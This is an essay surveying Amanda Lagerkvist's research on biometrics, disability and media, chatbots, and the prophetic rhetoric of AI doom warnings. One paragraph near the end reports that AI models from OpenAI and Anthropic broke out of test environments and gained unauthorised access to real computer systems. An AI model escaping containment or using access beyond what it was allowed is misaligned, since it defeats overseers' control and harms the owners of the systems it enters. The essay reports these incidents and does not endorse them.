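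They deliberately offer no list of principles. By 2022 there were already many such lists for AI, and most contained much the same values. The authors think these lists turn ethics into a right answer that ends the discussion, so that nobody examines what autonomy or dignity means. They also see a risk of "ethics washing", in which an organisation uses ethical language to make its products look responsible. They call their text a manifesto for a way of thinking, and hope that others will build more comprehensive frameworks on it.

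This is a fair complaint about lists, but open questions are no harder to abuse. An agency can hold a thoughtful workshop on human dignity and then buy the gates it had already chosen, without breaking a rule. The paper also does not keep strictly to its refusal. It says that developers must build care into biometric AI as a core principle, and it favours data practices that let people say no. At the border, such practices would mean that travellers could refuse the scan without a penalty, a rule an agency could follow and a court could enforce. More proposals like this would have helped BioMe keep its promise to bring ethics into the design process. Law was among BioMe's disciplines, but the university's biographies describe none of the six team members as a lawyer.

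### The exhibition and the book

BioMe ended with an exhibition, "Relational Technologies, Technological Relations", which Smolicki curated with the Hub. It ran from 7 February to 2 March 2025 at Färgfabriken, an art space in a former factory in Stockholm. The artists explored DNA tests sold as entertainment, how Netflix categorizes films, border technology, and the links between biometrics and older systems for measuring bodies. The media theorist Joanna Zylinska gave the keynote lecture, and Lagerkvist closed the opening weekend.

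The project's final report is an edited book, *Relational Technologies* (Lagerkvist and Smolicki 2025), which brings together scholars and artists on subjects that include face monitoring, voice recognition, biohacking and the use of biometrics to establish a person's age. Bloomsbury published the 288-page volume, and the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation paid to make the electronic edition free to read. Lagerkvist and Smolicki say they want "counter-measures" as well as understanding, a more practical aim than the 2022 article's. The stakes are easy to see in age assessment. Tudor has been studying medical age assessments in Swedish migration cases, where an official's decision can depend on what a body seems to show.

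### Dismedia and the palm reader

Lagerkvist's own part of BioMe, on disability, grew into a separate project. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Dismedia* (2022) records a grant of 2,696,000 kronor from the foundation, which supports research in the humanities and social sciences. Lagerkvist leads the project, which runs from 2023 to 2026. It starts from the wave of TikTok videos about ADHD in 2021, in which people described living with the condition and viewers recognised themselves, while self-diagnosis was increasing fast. Lagerkvist asks how the app helps and hinders people who discover something about themselves through it, and whether the app and ADHD resemble each other. She combines readings of the videos and algorithms with ethnography and history.

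The title refers to "dismediation", the idea that disability and media shape each other. People with disabilities have been central to the history of technology design, and a technology can disable people by assuming a certain kind of body. The grant summary treats the videos as a body of knowledge about ADHD. How much of it is medically sound is a separate question, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to seek a diagnosis.

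Lagerkvist applied the approach to biometrics in *The Senseless Machine*, a 2025 theoretical essay written with her BioMe colleagues Eriksson Lundström and Rogg. The essay examines a device that lets customers pay by holding a palm over a reader, which links the pattern of their veins to their money. It analyses the device using crip theory, a branch of disability studies that reclaims the insult "cripple" and questions the idea of a normal body, and places it in a history of judging human value by the hand that goes back to eugenics. A shop that accepted only palm payments would exclude customers without hands, however well the software worked.

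The *Dismedia* book covers more than TikTok. In the announcement of a March 2025 talk in Umeå, also titled *Dismedia* (Lagerkvist, 2025), she names palm recognition, language models and video platforms as her cases, and criticises the belief that humanity is defective and needs technology to repair it. The book was then in progress, under contract with the University of Michigan Press, and there is no sign that it has appeared.

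She has also joined projects led by others. The Mediated Planet (2020 to 2025), led by Sabine Höhler at KTH in Stockholm, deals with data for the United Nations' environmental goals. Intimate AI (2023 to 2026), led by Lina Eklund, studies how young women perceive themselves and know their bodies in an age of automation. Lagerkvist is also a member of At the End of the World, a research programme on apocalyptic ideas based at Lund University.

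### Helsinki and her present affiliation

Lagerkvist spent the academic year 2025/26 at the Helsinki Collegium for Advanced Studies, part of the University of Helsinki, working on *Dismedia*. The Collegium chose her as one of 16 Core Fellows from 453 applicants. Her fellowship ended on 14 August 2026.

Her affiliation at Uppsala has also changed, at least in print. Uppsala University's *Chronicle #1 2025* (2025) introduced her as newly affiliated with its Centre for Multidisciplinary Research on Religion and Society, and a 2026 article she wrote with Blaženka Scheuer and Mark Coeckelbergh gives the centre as her address. The biographical note for *Relational Technologies* places her professorship there. But the affiliation need not mean a new chair, since the university's *Affiliated researchers* lists her at the centre alongside scholars from fields as distant as astrophysics and private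 law. She remains a professor of media and communication studies at Uppsala.

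## Writing on AI's future: inevitability, chatbots and prophets of doom, 2020 to 2026

BioMe dealt with devices people already use. In three papers from the same years, Lagerkvist wrote about the AI imaginary, the shared stories and expectations about what AI is and what future it will bring. She had previously studied a promised future in Shanghai.

### An inevitable future

In *Digital Limit Situations* (2020), Lagerkvist argues that predictions about AI, hopeful or frightening, crowd out every other future. People who expect AI to cure disease and people who expect it to end humanity both assume that the future will be about AI. The same assumption drives international rivalry. She cites an American think tank that wants the coming "AI century" to be American and an executive at a Chinese arms company who calls growing military use of AI inevitable, both of whom see falling behind as the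 main danger.

She takes a commercial explanation for this way of talking from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who calls it "inevitabilism". In Zuboff's account, companies record what people do, predict what they will do next, and then steer them so that the prediction comes true. A shopping app that predicts a customer will buy shoes on Friday might send her a discount that morning. Zuboff thinks this threatens people's "right to the future tense", the freedom to decide what they will do and to promise it to others. Kierkegaard made a similar complaint in 1846, when he called his own time "the age of anticipation" because people calculated everything beforehand and so avoided choosing or acting.

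Lagerkvist takes her alternative from Jaspers. He accepted that data can capture a person's everyday existence, such as their job and habits. It can't capture what they will make of a limit situation, since they haven't yet decided. Lagerkvist also draws on the academic study of anticipation to distinguish forecasting, which extends the past into the future, from anticipation in the full sense, which stays open to surprise. She concludes that, by this standard, predictive AI doesn't anticipate.

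Lagerkvist calls the present a digital limit situation, in which rapid technological change and several linked crises confront people with their limits and call for responsible action. She also asks how far AI has the four properties of existential media, which the mourners' guestbook has. For example, an employment office might use software to score jobseekers by their chance of finding work. The software becomes part of the infrastructure of their lives. It leaves them uncertain, because a score may help or hurt their prospects. It also exposes how much they depend on others, some far more than the rest. Finally, it calls for a response from both the official who reads the score and the engineer who designed the software.

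Her demands follow from the fourth property. She wants engineers to work with humanities scholars on which futures to build, and asks whether the public could vet autonomous systems against goals such as justice and sustainability. She wants laws that limit the technology companies, whose own ethics programmes she distrusts. She also repeats her call for zones without automation, which she calls "no-go zones" here, and adds that people may refuse even a working system because they value something else. She even borrows a scenario from the Italian theorist Franco Berardi that she calls implausible, in which programmers and AI engineers worldwide undergo a political and ethical awakening.

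The essay has a problem with its central concept. Nobody can escape or master a limit situation such as death. If AI is one, it is as inevitable as its promoters claim. If people can regulate or refuse it, as Lagerkvist insists, it is what Jaspers called an ordinary situation. The passage she quotes from him about changing situations through law and politics is about ordinary situations. Her best reply is that people can change the technology but can't escape uncertainty and responsibility, though the word "digital" then adds less to the concept than it seems to.

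She is also too hard on forecasting. A government can use a climate model to see what will happen if it does nothing, and then act to prevent it. The shopping app is different because the company keeps the forecast to itself and uses it against the customer's interests. This difference supports Zuboff's complaint about who controls predictions better than Kierkegaard's complaint about calculation. Lagerkvist nearly concedes this at the end, where she asks for plans and policies alongside imagination and care.

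### Talking to a chatbot

In September 2023, Lagerkvist attended a Mass at Sofia Church in Stockholm where a young churchwarden announced that ChatGPT had written the day's intercession, a prayer for the care of creation. She shuddered, though the words were familiar and appropriate. Over coffee, another visitor wondered who the prayer's sender was.

Lagerkvist (2024) opens *Yearning for a You* with this scene. She calls the piece an experimental essay and builds it from field notes, interviews with AI professionals, published accounts by theologians and ethicists, and her own first conversation with a chatbot. She asks why people address a machine as somebody when they know it isn't.

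Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass showed in 1996 that people treat computers with the same manners they use with one another, and the media scholar Simone Natale argues that designers build on a human readiness to fall for illusions. Lagerkvist thinks these explanations leave something out. She draws on the philosopher Martin Buber, who described an inborn drive to turn everything into a "You". A baby stretches its hands into empty air, eventually finds a toy bear, and brings it to life in its imagination. Lagerkvist argues that adults do something similar with chatbots. They speak in the hope that someone will answer, because human beings depend on one another from the start. She calls this hope "relational expectancy".

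Most of her examples are of people who know a chatbot is not a person but treat it like one anyway. In 2020 the philosopher Henry Shevlin used GPT-3, an early language model, to stage an interview with the dead novelist Terry Pratchett. When the simulated Pratchett said he was scared, Shevlin felt "a twinge of obligation" to comfort him. In her own first chat, in 2022, Lagerkvist began by asking the machine who it was and how it was. Andreas, who leads an AI lab, told her that his colleagues grew attached to their model over time, but that the attachment reflects something about the person and nothing about the artifact. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer and priest, was an exception. He concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, and Google fired him.

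These cases fit both her explanation and the older ones. A chatbot writes "I" and asks how it can help, so a polite reply may come from habit. Most of the people in her examples are theologians, ethicists or builders of the systems, and they may be unusually ready to ask a machine who it is. A researcher could try to separate yearning from polite habit by checking whether lonely people address chatbots as persons more often than others do.

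### The existential test

Lagerkvist then uses an "existential test" to examine whether the chatbot can take part in what Jaspers called existential communication. Jaspers thought this deeper communication could begin when words fail, and that two people become themselves in it.

For Lagerkvist, the chatbot fails in two ways. It is too perfect, answering at once in faultless sentences, and the mistakes it does make are technical faults, not those of somebody struggling to be understood. She sees a deeper lack behind both failures, because the machine has no body, no place in the world and no needs, so there is nobody for the other speaker to care for.

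Engineers could change some of this by giving a machine a body or making it hesitate, but it would still fail, because Lagerkvist follows Jaspers in holding that existential communication can never be copied or modelled, and she treats humans as "irreducible to" technology. Fluent and clumsy answers both count against the machine, so nothing it did could count in its favour, and the test rules machines out by definition. She could have left the question open by asking only whether a being can suffer and depend on others, which a future machine might conceivably do. She also discusses Mark Coeckelbergh's view that moral standing grows out of how people relate to a thing, and on that view nobody could settle the answer in advance.

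The test works better as an account of what people want from one another. The churchgoers had a well-written prayer but still felt the lack of a sender, which is hard to explain if communication only means delivering suitable words.

### Two meanings of "existential"

In debates about AI, an "existential risk" is a threat to humanity's survival, but Lagerkvist uses "existential" for how finite people live, with their losses, dependence and search for meaning. A widow writing to a support group faces an existential question in this sense, even though humanity's survival is not at stake.

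Lagerkvist objects that the word "existential" has come to refer to extinction. She argues that a one-sided focus on a speculative future draws attention away from present harms such as biased data, and that talk of extinction is part of "a clever business model", since it advertises how powerful the technology is. But the two meanings overlap more than she acknowledges. In his 1958 book on the atom bomb, Jaspers treated the possible destruction of humanity as a demand on how people live now. A student who doubts, because of AI, that she will reach old age is in a similar position, whether or not she is right.

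### The prophets

Lagerkvist developed the argument about doom within At the End of the World, a programme on apocalyptic ideas that runs from 2023 to 2028. RJ's *At the End of the World* (2022) records a grant of 50,232,000 kronor to Lund University, where the theologian Jayne Svenungsson leads the programme. According to Lund University's *Is the end of the world nigh?*, the programme has 23 researchers from fields including law, history and theology. They ask when images of the end move people to act and when such images only paralyse them.

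One of those researchers is Blaženka Scheuer, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that leading voices on AI, whether or not they know it, repeat a pattern that Western culture inherited from the biblical prophets. This "prophetic memory" is an implicit template that gives the speakers' words authority because audiences already recognise it.

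The authors read tweets, books, interviews and news reports closely, as biblical scholars read scripture. They began with prominent figures in the international press in 2023, searched for AI together with words such as "apocalypse", and traced related material back to earlier years and forward into 2024. They chose texts that displayed the rhetoric they wanted to examine, and say they don't aim to be comprehensive. Their method can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or whether climate scientists and epidemiologists sound any different.

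The historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" resembles Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light. Both images undo the creation story in Genesis. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, describes suddenly changing his mind about how soon machines will surpass people, and the authors present this as a flash of insight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, told *The Guardian* that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than 50.

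The case for seeing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a prophet is weaker. The authors connect his habit of saying "we'll see" with the Hebrew words for a prophet, which come from verbs of seeing. They admit that the phrase is common but argue that it matters who says it. They also count Harari's denial that he is a prophet as a parallel, because Amos denied it too. It is hard to see what could count against the comparison if both claiming the role and refusing it support it.

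### Does the form make the warning false?

A doctor who tells a smoker that he will die unless he quits also combines doom, hope and moral instruction, but we learn nothing about the state of the smoker's lungs by noticing this.

Lagerkvist and colleagues don't estimate the risk of extinction, and they never say it is zero. In a closing note they list three biblical signs of a false prophet: speaking for the wrong god, speaking without a commission, and making predictions that fail. They conclude that only events will show which AI prophets are true. Their tone is more sceptical than that conclusion, but their argument gives no reason to think the warnings are mistaken.

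Critics who want to show that need a different kind of study. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and asked what made each imagined future plausible. They found many bold claims with little support, and definitions of AI that assumed human-like minds. These findings weaken the arguments in those papers but don't settle the question, since the reviewers ran their search in September 2024 and note that much of the debate takes place in blogs and books. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives*. These incidents are far from extinction, but they bear on whether people can control such systems.

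One forecast in the article has already come true. In 2022 Altman said that experts were wrong to think language models would never produce "net new knowledge". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, which used algebraic number theory to solve a geometry problem. Altman was right about this, but that doesn't mean anyone's forecasts about extinction are right. The example shows the limits of reading forecasts as performances, because this approach offers no way to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

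### Who gains from the warnings

The authors' boldest claim is that the AI industry founds its power and revenue on prophetic memory. They argue that talk of doom makes the technology seem immense and talk of salvation makes its builders seem indispensable. They point out that Altman signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 while his company raced ahead. They also note that such stories seem to attract investment, but offer no figures.

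They also group critics of the industry with its leaders. Harari is a historian, and Hinton, according to Fortune (2026), left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe a surge of public attention afterwards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He had little to gain from making Anthropic look powerful. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, an outcome that a marketing department would be unlikely to want.

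The authors' best reply is that Coxon can mean every word and still persuade investors that the product is extraordinary. Two months later, Anthropic raised more than 81 billion dollars in the largest stock market launch on record, despite its own warnings of existential threats, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. This shows that warnings and profit can coexist, but showing that the warnings helped would require comparing companies that warn with equally capable ones that don't.

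The reply also requires Lagerkvist to soften her language. "A clever business model" suggests a plan, and so does the abstract of her talk, Umeå University's *Seminar* (2024), in which she proposes that the industry and its pundits are "exploiting" apocalyptic feeling. The claim that an effect is unintended is easier to defend, but it gives less reason to blame anyone.

The story of Amos offers a way to tell the speakers apart. When a priest tells him to go and earn his bread by prophesying elsewhere, Amos answers that he is no prophet but a herdsman who tends fig trees. The paper quotes his denial but omits his occupation, which meant he didn't need anyone to pay him for his warnings. A researcher who gives up his shares to issue a warning resembles Amos more than a chief executive raising money does, and he is closer still to the awakened engineers Lagerkvist hoped for in 2020.
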